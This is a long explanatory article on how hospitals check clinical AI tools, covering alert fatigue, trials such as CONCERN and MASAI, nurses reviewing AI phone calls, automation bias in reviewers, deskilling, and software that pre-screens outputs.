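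Mitchell estimates that about half of the alerts from Kaiser's central monitoring team are false. If he is right, and each alert takes five minutes to check, staff spend ten minutes checking for each true case, far less than with Epic's model at any of the four health systems. He complains that the checks pull nurses away from patients they already know are at high risk, because hospital policy requires bedside staff to assess every flagged patient. Kaiser replied that its tools support clinicians, who make the decisions, and that it rigorously tests and continuously monitors the tools.

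False alarms can also make nurses slower to respond to true ones. Nogueira and Gleason describe Maria, a home nurse whose tablet warned her that a patient with heart failure had gained three pounds and had high blood pressure. She rushed over and found him laughing with his grandson after a weekend of eating his daughter's dumplings. After three false alarms in a month, she now delays her response while she tries to judge which alerts are real. This alert may not have been a mistake, though, because doctors commonly ask people with heart failure to report sudden weight gain, which can mean that fluid is building up. Maria had to see the patient to rule that out, which for a home nurse means travelling to him.

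*AI Comes for Nursing*, which Wells and Park published with the AI Now Institute in November 2026, describes how such checks add up over a shift. Its central character, Susan, is a fictional composite based on real nurses' experiences. She is with one patient when a remote "virtual nurse" sends her to another who might fall. Later she checks AI-written chart summaries and AI-generated orders for errors. By the end of a 12-hour night she has dealt with at least eight kinds of AI. A patient throws a shoe at one of them, an on-screen discharge program that can't follow his accent.

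AI Now is critical of the AI industry, and its stated aims in healthcare include examining AI companies' business practices and the effects of AI on workers' dignity. Wells and Park drew on focus groups and workshops with nurses, as well as news and industry sources. They argue that technical benchmarks aren't enough to judge a tool, because tools also change who holds power at work. Their account can help identify checks that a hospital might forget to count, but because it uses a composite character, it can't show how often nurses make those checks or how long they take.

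The critical accounts also share sources. Wells and Park cite Scientific American's reporting and a survey by National Nurses United, and Beebe appears both in Scientific American and in National Nurses United's magazine. Unions have an interest in showing that AI doesn't reduce the need for nurses, and hospitals and suppliers have an interest in showing that it works. But Brad Goettl, chief nursing officer of the American Nurses Enterprise, also worries that new tools could make nursing more burdensome, even though he is enthusiastic about sepsis models.

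### A warning system built on nurses' worry

Goettl is enthusiastic because software can combine small signs. In *Brad Goettl wants bedside nurses to help decide how hospitals use AI* (Hagland, 2026), his example is a heart rate that rises from 87 to 92, 107 and then 125 over six hours. A monitor may sound an alarm only at 125, but a model could detect the trend earlier and connect it with a borderline fever, a nurse's note about vomiting and an old wound infection that the patient forgot to mention.

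CONCERN, an early warning system developed at Columbia University, goes further and uses the nurses' own behaviour as evidence:

1. A nurse who is uneasy about a patient looks in more often, takes extra measurements and writes comments in the record.
2. The software analyses the timing and frequency of these entries, together with the nurses' notes, and estimates the patient's risk of deteriorating in the next 24 hours.
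3. It updates the estimate every hour and shows a green, yellow or red icon on the patient list, where the patient's nurses and doctors can all see it.

CONCERN's icon doesn't interrupt anyone. *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors* compares it to the coloured paper nurses could put in the front of a paper chart. In electronic records, colleagues rarely open the comments in which nurses express concern. A nurse has already done much of the laborious bedside checking, and the software draws colleagues' attention to it.

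In *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System*, Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 74 hospital units to use the system or continue as usual. The trial covered 60,893 hospital stays.

| | CONCERN | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital stays | 33,024 | 27,869 |
| Deaths as the first serious event | 181 | 265 |
| Share of stays | 0.55% | 0.95% |

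After adjustment for differences between patients, the risk of death was 35.6% lower with CONCERN. Stays were also shorter, and the risk of sepsis was 7.5% lower. NEJM Journal Watch calculates that hospitals would need to use the system for 250 patients to prevent one death. If nurses and doctors spent ten extra minutes on each of those patients because of the system (an invented figure), preventing one death would take about 42 hours of staff time. Most hospitals would consider that an excellent use of staff, even though it saves no labour.

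The trial's counts of 181 and 265 deaths include only patients for whom death was the first serious event. They exclude patients who died after an unplanned transfer to intensive care, and the risk of such transfers was 25% higher with CONCERN. Earlier transfers may be how the system saves lives, but they could also have removed some deaths from the count. The trial later appeared in *Nature Medicine*, and a correction followed.

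Other trials have been less encouraging. In *Clinical Surveillance Technologies in Nonintensive Care Unit Hospital Settings*, Yin, Li and colleagues (2026) pooled randomised trials of systems that monitor patients for deterioration outside intensive care. For predictive models, they estimated odds of death 1.22 times those under standard care, with a plausible range of 0.61 to 2.31. Their mortality analysis covers only 13,716 observations, so it can't include the CONCERN trial, which was several times larger. They suggest that how staff receive and respond to alerts may matter as much as the type of algorithm.

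CONCERN also gives hospitals little reason to cut nursing hours. In Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives*, Rossetti says the system wouldn't work without nurses' decisions and expert opinions. If a ward had too few nurses to make extra visits to the patients they were worried about, the software would have less data to use.

### Mount Sinai's AI caller

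Phone calls before a procedure are easier to check than a patient's condition, because the important parts are in a transcript. At Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, an AI voice system called Sofiya calls patients the day before a cardiac catheterisation, in which a doctor threads a thin tube into the heart's blood vessels. It tells them when to arrive and when to stop eating, asks about allergies and medicines, and answers questions. It passes requests for advice about medicines to a nurse.

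Annapoorna Kini, who directs the unit, says Sofiya saved more than 200 nursing hours in five months. Denash Forbes, a nurse at Mount Sinai for 37 years, testified to the New York City Council that nurses still have to check its work. Scientific American reports both claims, and the hospital's own research suggests both are true.

Kini, Vengrenyuk and colleagues (2026), in *Utilizing an AI-assisted virtual agent for pre-procedural patient calling*, report on the first 90 days, in which Sofiya made 806 calls:

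| Outcome | Share of calls |
|---|---|
| Completed, no call from a nurse needed | 36.6% |
| Completed, but a nurse rang back to clarify something | 37.7% |
| Handed over to a person | 12.2% |
| Incomplete | 13.6% |

The paper's headline success rate of 86.4% includes the first three rows, so it counts many calls that still needed a person as successes. Nurses also monitored every transcript. Over the next 90 days, the share of AI calls that needed no call from a nurse rose to 42.6%, according to *Voice AI Supports Pre-Procedural Cardiac Calls*, an account of the team's later study. A nurse still reviewed every call before the report entered the patient's record.

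Sofiya can save time despite all this checking because the follow-up calls are short. In the later study they averaged 8.9 minutes per patient, compared with an estimated 20 minutes when nurses made the calls themselves. The calculated saving was 37.3 twelve-hour shifts a year, or 448 hours. That is about 187 hours in five months, close to Kini's figure.

The two claims are therefore compatible if the 8.9 minutes include everything nurses do, from reading transcripts to calling patients back and correcting reports. The old figure of 20 minutes also needs to be measured. If those calls took 15 minutes, the saving per patient would fall from 11.1 minutes to 6.1. The hospital could find out by timing nurses for a few weeks under each arrangement.

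Setting up the system also took work. Kini told Becker's Hospital Review, in *Meet Sofiya, Mount Sinai’s latest AI assistant*, that three people reviewed every call in the first 90 days, and that the team had reviewed over 4,000 minutes of calls. If all three had listened to 4,000 minutes in full, it would have taken them a combined 200 hours, though reading transcripts is quicker. The review found six wrong or unsupported answers that led to incomplete calls in the first phase, including a wrong callback number and incorrect information about staying overnight, and none in the second phase.

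Even the full saving of 37 shifts is only about a quarter of one nursing post, since a nurse who works three 12-hour shifts a week works about 150 a year. Sofiya's patients were also relatively easy to call, because the study included only English speakers who could manage without an interpreter or a carer.

Mount Sinai could save more if nurses reviewed only the doubtful calls, but the software would then have to identify those calls. *Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work* describes a trial with 2,185 outpatients in which a voice chatbot answered questions and a nurse stepped in when the software detected uncertainty. Patients were more satisfied than with nurses alone, and ratings of accuracy and safety were similar. But when researchers later reviewed 40 answers that were uncertain or potentially harmful, they found the software had failed to flag six of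 them for a nurse.

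## Testing whether the human reviewer catches the errors

In a hospital's records, a missed error looks just like a correct output, so the hospital can't use signed notes and approved drafts to count the errors its reviewers miss. Whether the AI is worth using can depend on that number. In the invented phone-call example, the nurse caught 70% of the AI's errors and the net saving was 6.1 minutes per call. If the nurse caught only 35%, 5.2% of all calls would go into the record with a mistake and, at the same 300 minutes of harm per missed error, there would be a net loss of 1.9 minutes per call. With those figures, the AI is worth using only if the nurse catches more than about 43% of its errors.

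### How to run a planted-error test

The most direct way to measure a detection rate is to plant errors and count how many the reviewers catch. For the follow-up calls, a hospital could do it like this:

1. Take AI reports that experts have confirmed as correct, and put one known error into each. The errors should resemble those the AI really makes, including omissions. For example, the patient mentions a fever in the transcript and the report leaves it out.
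2. Mix the altered reports into the normal workload at roughly the rate of real errors. Tell staff that such tests happen, but not when, or which reports are involved.
3. Set the software to hold back every altered report after the nurse approves it, so that none enters a patient's record.
4. Count the planted errors the nurses catch and the correct reports they wrongly reject.
5. Record how long each review takes. A nurse who catches 90% of the errors by spending 15 minutes on each report would have been quicker making the calls.

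If nurses catch 14 of 20 planted errors, the measured rate is 70%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 48% to 85%. If they catch 70 of 100, the range narrows to 60% to 78%. A central team that handles 200 calls a day could plant four errors a day and reach 100 in five working weeks.

The test covers only errors that someone can plant, so it excludes mistakes that leave no trace in the transcript. Researchers use invented cases because it would be dangerous to label a deteriorating patient on a ward as stable to see whether anyone notices.

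### What reviewers missed

Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes such a test by researchers from MedStar Health, Georgetown University and the Naval Research Laboratory. They asked 20 primary care doctors to review and edit 18 AI-drafted replies to patients, four of which contained significant errors. One draft misspelt the name of a drug, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth dismissed a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

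At least 13 of the 20 doctors (65%) missed each error, and between 35% and 45% sent each faulty draft unedited. Five caught the ketoacidosis error, and only one corrected all four errors. Afterwards, 90% said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% believed its drafts were safe to use.

The researchers suggest that the doctors became less watchful because most of the drafts were fine. If so, they might do even worse in a clinic where the AI errs in one of 50 drafts instead of four of 18. But the doctors knew that no patient would receive these replies, and may have taken less care than usual. A test with 20 doctors and four errors is too small to show which effect is larger.

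*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough scrutiny. To tell it apart from ordinary mistakes, researchers have to compare how people perform with correct advice, wrong advice and no advice. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) describes how Dane Morey and colleagues did this with 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses. Each participant looked at the vital signs and laboratory results of ten patients and rated from 0 to 10 how concerned they were about an emergency for each one. They had no AI help with some patients, and for the others they saw the AI's estimate of the chance of an emergency, its notes on the relevant data, or both.

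Accurate AI predictions improved participants' performance by 50% to 60%, but when the AI was most wrong, performance fell by more than 100%. These percentages describe a score based on the ratings, so they can't be converted into a detection rate. Nearly all the participants were students, and experienced nurses might do better. Still, the participants could see the data that contradicted the AI.

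*Automation Bias in AI-Decision Support*, by Kücking, Hübner and colleagues, measures this more directly. In the winter of 2023–24, 133 nurses and 77 doctors in Germany judged from photographs whether moisture had softened the skin at the edge of a wound. They judged six images alone and six with advice from an AI system. The advice was wrong for half of the images, and nobody had told them it could be. Nurses agreed with 39% of the wrong recommendations and doctors with 38%, counting each "not sure" as half an agreement. Some would have made the same mistakes without advice, so these rates overstate the AI's influence.

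In *Impact of AI recommendation correctness on diagnostic accuracy in clinical decision-making*, Kücking, Busch and colleagues (2026) analysed 1,338 decisions of the same type by 223 doctors and nurses. The odds of a correct decision were ten times as high with correct advice as with wrong advice. For example, if half of them judged a wound correctly despite wrong advice, 91% would judge it correctly with correct advice, which is less than twice as many.

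Experienced reviewers catch more errors, but they still miss some. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
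|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The experiment shows that wrong suggestions can mislead radiologists, but it doesn't give a realistic estimate of how often this happens, because the suggestions were wrong far more often than those of screening software in use and the readings affected no patients. In another experiment that Sánchez cites, wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount when researchers attributed it to a human expert, which may help explain why a "primed" second check by a nurse catches so little.

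AI can also mislead people by failing to flag a problem. Ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 sets of images with and without AI prompts. On the cancers the AI missed, their median detection rate was 71% when they worked alone and 39% with the prompts. The study was small, but it is worrying for sepsis alerts, because nurses who look less closely at patients the software hasn't flagged may miss some cases they would once have found.

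*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial from 2025, found that training in AI didn't prevent doctors from following wrong advice. The 44 physicians, all in Pakistan, had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had deliberately put errors into the suggestions for three of the cases.

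The physicians with the faulty suggestions got 76.1% of their first-choice diagnoses right, compared with 90.5% for the others. If the whole difference came from the three altered cases, they scored about 29 percentage points lower on those cases. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read a faulty suggestion was probably larger.

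### How accurate must the AI be if reviewers miss errors?

If reviewers miss a lot, the AI has to make few errors to begin with. Tajima, in *Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing* (2026), uses a simulation to estimate how few. It rests on one multiplication:

Error rate = reliance × (1 − *A*)

*A* is the AI's accuracy, and *reliance* is the share of decisions in which the clinician follows the AI's advice. In this version, a clinician who rejects the advice is always right.

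Clinicians rely on the AI more when it is more accurate or the task is more complex, and less when they have more experience. For a novice on a highly complex task, reliance is 0.671 + 0.301 × *A*, where *A* is the AI's accuracy. If the AI is right 70% of the time, the novice follows it in 88% of decisions, and 0.88 × 0.30 = 26% of decisions are wrong. To keep errors below 10%, the AI must be right about 89% of the time. The table gives the accuracy required for other combinations.

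| Clinician and task | Errors below 10% | Errors below 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Novice, high complexity | 0.89 | 0.78 |
| Novice, low complexity | 0.85 | 0.67 |
| Ten years' experience, high complexity | 0.88 | 0.74 |
| Ten years' experience, low complexity | 0.81 | 0.54 |

The AI needs an accuracy of 0.89 to meet the target when novices check its work, and would need 0.90 if they accepted everything without reading it. The check makes so little difference because, under the model's assumptions, novices reject only 6% of what such an AI tells them.

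The simulation's main weakness is the source of that assumption. Tajima based reliance on three experiments in which 3,502 laypeople, recruited online, used a computer model to help predict whether a speed-dating participant would want to meet their date again. A nurse deciding whether a patient is bleeding has training that those people lacked and far more to lose from a wrong answer. Tajima set the effects of experience and complexity by judgement and describes the thresholds as illustrative.

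Those experiments also mostly counted how often people agreed with the computer, so someone who had reached the same answer independently counted as relying on it. This probably exaggerates how often people follow wrong answers, and correcting for that could change the thresholds a good deal. In one variation, where clinicians overturn half of the wrong recommendations they would otherwise have accepted, the accuracy a novice needs from the AI to keep errors on complex tasks below 20% falls from 0.78 to 0.52. A hospital would learn more by planting errors and measuring its own detection rate than by adopting any of these thresholds.

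Tajima also puts the accuracy of general-purpose language models on complex clinical tasks at 50% to 70%. That would be far too low, but the range is a poor guide to current models because it comes from two papers published in 2024, one of which tested GPT-4.

### When clinicians overrule a correct answer

Clinicians who reject the AI's advice aren't always right, of course. Tajima's fuller model allows for this by adding a second term, in which *R* is reliance and *p* is the clinician's accuracy when acting alone:

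Error rate = *R* × (1 − *A*) + (1 − *R*) × (1 − *p*)

In the model, a clinician with ten years' experience follows the AI in only 57% of simple decisions, even if the AI is never wrong. If that clinician is right 80% of the time when acting alone, the pair gets 8.6% of decisions wrong (0.43 × 0.20). Improving the AI could not remove these errors, because they all come from the clinician overruling a correct answer.

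Goh and colleagues found a similar gap in a randomised trial of 50 physicians, which Sánchez also reviews. Physicians who could use GPT-4 on complex written cases had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those who used only conventional resources. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians may have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impressions, or they may have asked the model poor questions, but the trial didn't measure which.

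Doctors' edits to AMIE's diagnoses are clearer evidence of harmful overrides, since they made the diagnosis worse more than three times as often as they improved it. In the trial that Lijo cites, however, physicians with GPT-4 reasoned better than those without it. Whether a physician working with an AI does better than the AI alone depends on how selectively the physician overrules it.

A review reduces errors only if it corrects more than it introduces:

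(1 − *A*) × detection rate > *A* × share of correct answers the reviewer overrules

In this invented example, the reviewer corrects 40% of the AI's errors but replaces 3% of its correct answers with wrong ones.

| AI's accuracy | Wrong without review | Errors corrected | Errors introduced | Wrong after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20.0% | 8.0% | 2.4% | 14.4% |
| 90% | 10.0% | 4.0% | 2.7% | 8.7% |
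| 95% | 5.0% | 2.0% | 2.9% | 5.9% |
| 99% | 1.0% | 0.4% | 3.0% | 3.6% |

This reviewer is useful until the AI reaches an accuracy of about 93%. Above that, the review introduces more errors than it corrects. If the AI is right 99% of the time, review avoids adding errors overall only if the reviewer is at least 99 times as likely to overrule a wrong answer as a correct one.

The trials tested GPT-4 and an early version of AMIE, so they don't measure the gap between current models and the doctors who use them. Harmful overrides become a more serious concern as models improve, unless clinicians learn to defer to the models more often. In the speed-dating data, people's agreement with the advice rose only about 2 percentage points for every 10-point rise in its accuracy, though clinicians might adjust more.

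This weakens the case for a human check mainly when the reviewer and the AI have the same information. Hart had seen his patient's dialysis catheter, so even a high average accuracy would not have justified following the alert. The calculation also treats all errors as equally harmful. A hospital might accept several needless changes to harmless messages to catch one morphine overdose.

AMIE's reviewers did better with facts than with judgements, so a hospital could let reviewers correct details on their own but require a second opinion before they replace the AI's diagnosis.

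### Losing the skill needed to check

Reviewers may later catch fewer errors than they did when tested, because people who rely on AI may get worse at doing the work themselves. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and AI software can mark possible growths on the screen. Hospitals judge colonoscopy quality partly by the *adenoma detection rate*, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma (a growth that can turn into cancer).

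*Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 doctors at four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021. Each doctor had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The researchers compared only examinations done without AI, 795 from the three months before the software arrived and 648 from the three months after. The detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. Rogelberg (2025) reports that the result surprised Marcin Romańczyk, who conducted the study, and that he thought over-reliance on AI might partly explain it.

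The study wasn't randomised, and Zhou points out that it's unclear whether chance decided which of the later patients went without AI. The two groups differed, though not always in ways that would explain the fall. The later group had more men, who are more likely to have adenomas, so the rate should have risen slightly. More seriously, the study didn't report how long the doctors spent withdrawing the camera, which is when they look for growths. If they hurried on days without AI, they could have found fewer adenomas without losing any skill.

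Three months also seems a short time for doctors with an average of 28 years' experience to forget how to spot an adenoma. A change in attention is at least as plausible and might be easier to reverse. The doctors found about as many advanced adenomas per examination as before, and they found eight cancers in the later group compared with six in the earlier one.

AI may still benefit patients overall while it is switched on. Zhou cites a review of 44 randomised trials in which the detection rate was 44.7% with AI and 36.7% without it. Any loss of skill would matter when the system goes down, or when the doctor has to notice a growth the software hasn't marked.

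New staff may never acquire the skill. Catalini and colleagues expect AI to take over the routine work that builds experience, a problem they call the "missing junior loop". Organisations that save money on beginners will later have fewer people who can check the AI. They also describe a "codifier's curse", in which experts who record what they know help to train the systems that replace them.

These predictions come from an economic model, and the colonoscopy study can't confirm them because it followed experienced doctors. There is some evidence that beginners are worse at checking AI work. In the radiography study *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis, decision switching*, wrong AI feedback lowered accuracy by 4.8 percentage points among all participants and by 9.6 points among students.

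Nursing has some protection because new nurses will still learn what a sick person looks like by washing, turning and talking to patients. But they may get less practice in putting those observations together. A nurse who has only ever edited AI-written assessments may find it hard to notice what is missing from one.

### What has been shown to help

Kücking and Hübner's wound study supports training people in the clinical task itself. Participants with a certificate in wound care agreed with 29% of the AI's wrong recommendations, compared with 46% for those without one. The gap was about 12 percentage points after adjusting for profession, diagnostic skill and other differences. The training was not assigned at random, so people who chose to take it may already have been more careful. Participants who saw more benefit in the AI were also more likely to accept its mistakes.

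It's less clear what training about AI achieves. In the Pakistani trial, wrong advice could still mislead doctors who had taken a 20-hour course. But as Sánchez points out, every participant had taken the course, so untrained doctors might have done even worse.

In the Ohio State experiment, the AI's notes on the patient's data had very little effect on how concerned participants were, even when the notes didn't support its prediction. Explanations like these are a popular remedy because in theory they give the reviewer something to check. In this experiment, though, the prediction appeared as a solid red bar, and Mike Rayo, one of the researchers, said it "swept everything else away". A hospital could try showing the notes first, or leaving out the bar.

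Another option is to make reviewers commit to an answer before they see the AI's. Participants in the radiography study did this, and wrong feedback reduced their accuracy far less than wrong suggestions reduced that of the radiologists reading mammograms. The two studies differ too much for a fair comparison, but the method at least ensures that reviewers have their own opinion to compare with the AI's.

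But forming an independent opinion uses up the time the AI was supposed to save. That may be acceptable for a small number of dangerous outputs, such as morphine doses.

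## Letting software do part of the checking

If software can pick out the outputs most likely to be wrong, a hospital that can't afford a second opinion on every output could get one for just those. Laboratories have done this with blood tests for years, and Sweden has tried it in breast screening.

### Blood results that go out unread

The biochemistry laboratory of a 535-bed university hospital in Çanakkale, Turkey, runs about 270,000 tests a month. Until 2023, a specialist approved the results before they reached the ward. Çinpolat (2026), in *The effect of auto-verification on turnaround time*, describes the software that now releases most of them with nobody looking. *Designing and Evaluating an Autoverification RCV-Based System for Thyroid Function Profiles* gives a typical sequence of rules:

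1. Quality control: the laboratory regularly measures samples whose values it already knows. If the analyser gets those wrong, the software holds back patients' results.
2. Instrument flags: the software holds a result if the analyser reports a problem, such as a clot, a bubble or too little blood.
3. Limits: the result must fall within a set range.
4. Comparison with the last result: the new result mustn't differ too much from the patient's previous one.

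To decide what counts as too much, Çinpolat's laboratory allows for the analyser's own variation, *A*, and the natural variation within one person, *P*, both in per cent:

Largest allowed change = 1.96 × √2 × √(*A*² + *P*²)

The √2 accounts for variation in both the old and the new result, and the 1.96 sets the limit so that chance variation alone would exceed it only about 5% of the time. If *A* were 2% and *P* 4.8%, the limit would be 14.4%, which is the laboratory's figure for potassium. A rise from 4.0 to 4.7 is 17.5%, which exceeds the limit, so a specialist would see it even though both values are normal.

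The laboratory also compares related tests. A potassium above 7 is an emergency if it is real, but together with a low calcium it suggests that an additive from another tube has contaminated the sample.

A result that breaks any rule goes to a specialist, along with the reason. Staff also review every dangerously high or low value, after alerting the clinician. The software released 71% of results overall. Among the chemistry tests, the rate ranged from 48% for glucose to 98% for LDL cholesterol. But the software released every result for only 21% of tubes, because one held result is enough to rule a tube out. It therefore saves much more work if the specialist looks only at the held result instead of rereading the whole report. Elsewhere, *Design and evaluation of a LIS-based autoverification system for coagulation assays* reports that 79% of samples passed, and *Establishment and application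 of autoverification system for HbA1c testing* gives rates of 79% to 84% for a test of long-term blood sugar.

Çinpolat measured waiting times rather than staff hours. The median wait fell by 6 minutes for emergency tests and 12 minutes for routine ones.

As with formal proofs of software, much of the effort comes beforehand. The laboratory spent about six months testing the rules on some 1.3 million results. Even so, the rules check only whether a result is plausible, and a plausible result can be wrong. If someone swaps the labels on tubes from two healthy patients, both sets of results may pass.

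### How good does the sorting have to be?

In the invented phone-call example, a nurse spends four minutes on each transcript and catches 70% of the AI's errors. In a second version of the example, software sends the nurse only 30% of the transcripts and clears the rest, while the other figures stay the same.

| What the nurse reads (invented figures) | Reading time per call, averaged over all calls | Staff time saved | Calls with a missed error | Net saving |
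|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every transcript, 4 minutes each | 4.0 minutes | 7.3 minutes | 2.4% | 6.1 minutes |
| 30% of transcripts, containing 80% of the errors, 4 minutes each | 1.2 minutes | 10.3 minutes | 3.5% | 5.7 minutes |
| 30% of transcripts, containing 90% of the errors, 4 minutes each | 1.2 minutes | 10.2 minutes | 3.0% | 7.3 minutes |
| 30% of transcripts, containing 90% of the errors, 8 minutes each | 2.4 minutes | 8.8 minutes | 1.4% | 10.5 minutes |

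Sorting frees a lot of staff time in every version, but it's worthwhile only if the software flags at least 83% of the errors for staff. In the trial where a nurse backed up a voice chatbot, the software flagged 34 (85%) of the 40 uncertain or potentially harmful answers that researchers reviewed, which would only just be enough here.

The last row has the best result because the nurse uses some of the saved time to properly read the transcripts the software flagged as doubtful. To learn what share of errors the software misses, a hospital also needs someone to read a random sample of the cleared transcripts.

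### One radiologist or two

In much of Europe, two radiologists read every screening mammogram. The Swedish MASAI trial tested whether most women could safely have one reader instead. AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows* reports that an AI system scored each scan from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. Scans scoring 10 went to two radiologists, and the rest went to one. The AI also highlighted suspicious areas for the readers.

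The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to this arrangement or to ordinary double reading. According to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, the AI arrangement cut the work of reading scans by 44% and found 29% more cancers. If ordinary screening takes 200 readings per 100 women, a 44% cut leaves about 112.

Finding more cancers doesn't prove that the readers missed fewer dangerous ones, since some small cancers might never have caused trouble. The main test was therefore the number of *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one, or within two years. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, give the final results:

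| | AI-supported | Two readers |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

AusDoc's headline figure of 12% fewer interval cancers is the difference between 1.55 and 1.76, or roughly 11 women. The plausible range runs from 35% fewer to 18% more, so the trial doesn't show a reduction, only that the AI arrangement was no more than 20% worse, the margin the researchers set in advance. The arrangement also used far less of the radiologists' time.

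This is strong evidence for sorting, but a radiologist still looked at every scan, so the software mostly replaced the second look. The AI both sorted and marked the scans, so we can't tell from the trial how much each contributed. Prompts can make readers less likely to find cancers the AI has missed, as in the small British study, but in MASAI any such loss was evidently smaller than the gain.

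The results also took a long time. The last women joined in December 2022, and the final results appeared in January 2026, because an interval cancer can take two years to become detectable.

### Checking a summary against the chart

Text has no normal range, so software needs something else to compare it with. Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2025), in *VeriFact*, used the patient's own record. Their system works as follows:

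1. A language model splits the text into short statements, such as "The patient has a history of COPD".
2. It does the same with every note in the patient's record.
3. For each statement, a search finds the most relevant facts in the record, up to 50 of them in the best version.
4. The model judges whether those facts support the statement, fail to support it or don't address it, and gives a reason.

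In one example, an AI-written summary listed worsening septic shock as the reason for a patient's breathing tube. According to the nursing notes, the tube was for a procedure, so VeriFact marked the statement as unsupported. It also marked "vomiting" as absent from the retrieved notes.

This kind of checking is slow by hand. Clinicians spent 1,618 hours labelling 13,290 statements for the study. Three clinicians labelled each statement, so each judgement took nearly two and a half minutes on average. At that speed, one clinician would need over an hour to check the 30 statements in the example. A clinician who had just read the chart would be quicker, but software that left only three statements to check would still save a lot of time.

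On sentences from AI-written summaries, VeriFact's verdicts matched the clinicians' final verdict 92.7% of the time, while individual clinicians agreed with each other 84.7% of the time. Chung and colleagues conclude that the system beats the average clinician at this task. But the comparison favors VeriFact, because a single clinician would probably also agree more often with the group's verdict than with another individual's. Agreement also doesn't measure the share of errors caught. If nine statements in ten were true, software that approved everything would score 90%. When at least one clinician thought a sentence lacked support, the clinicians agreed only 31% of the time, so the right verdict on these sentences is often unclear.

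The record can also help a human checker. VeriFact keeps the type, author and date of the note behind each fact. A draft that displayed these beside each sentence would let a nurse check it without searching through 400 pages. A link to the source note makes it easy to catch an invented statement or a wrong date, but it can also point to a genuine entry that a later note corrected.

Neither method finds omissions, and both treat the chart as true. If a doctor once recorded the wrong diagnosis and colleagues copied it forward, the software will count it as supported. If a nurse adds something she saw at the bedside that isn't in the chart, the software will find no support for it, even if it is correct. VeriFact did worse on summaries written by doctors, who knew things that weren't in the available notes, and its agreement with clinicians fell to about 79% even when it only had to classify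 statements as supported or unsupported.

Software that reads a note without the chart has even less information to work with. *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection* (Zhang and Beheshti, 2026) tested 15 models on pairs of notes that differed by one sentence, which was wrong in one version and right in the other. The models saw one note at a time. Random guessing would classify both notes correctly in 25% of pairs, and 13 of the 15 models did worse. They often quoted the sentence that differed but gave the same answer for both versions.

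These were small and medium-sized models that a hospital could run on its own computers, so leading models may do much better. The test is useful for any model. A checker that flags every note catches every planted error, so a hospital should also test it on the correct version of each note.

### What text can't show

The economist Tom Cunningham expects people to start attaching such checks to their documents. In *LLM verification* (2025), he imagines a checklist at the top of a text, with marks from several AI models for accuracy, logic and readability. One of his examples is an infection prevention plan, which AI could compare with the relevant protocols.

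Cunningham distinguishes between *internal* properties, which are easy to check because human judgement settles them, and *external* ones, which are hard to check because they depend on facts about the world. The clarity of an infection plan is internal, but whether fewer patients get infections is external, and the ward would have to count infections to find out. Consistency with a protocol or a chart falls somewhere in between, since checking it requires only another document. Software can make that comparison very easy, and people may then mistake it for a check on the patient.

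Studies in Kenya and Nigeria measured both kinds of property, using AI to check clinicians rather than the other way round.

### When the AI checks the clinician

Penda Health runs clinics in and around Nairobi, staffed mainly by clinical officers, who have three years of training and a supervised internship. Its tool AI Consult reads the officer's notes during the visit and responds at each stage, such as when the officer enters a diagnosis. A green tick means no concerns, and a yellow bell marks advice the officer can ignore. A red warning stays on the screen until the officer acknowledges it, but the officer still makes the decision.

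*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to officers with and without AI Consult. Independent doctors rated the notes from a sample of visits without knowing which group they came from. Officers with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. OpenAI, whose GPT-4o model powers the tool, paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

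The colours were a useful but rough guide to where the errors were:

| AI Consult's final colour | Visits with a diagnostic error | Visits with a treatment error |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 46% | 68% |
| Yellow | 35% | 54% |
| Green | 21% | 34% |

If Penda had asked senior doctors to review only the red visits, they would have missed treatment errors in a third of the green ones. Some of these may be differences of opinion, because two doctors rating the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained an error.

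At first, officers with the tool left almost as many red warnings unresolved as officers without it would have. Penda then began coaching them and showing them how they compared with colleagues. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red warning fell to about 20%, versus 40% without the tool. So the tool's benefit depended partly on managers' time.

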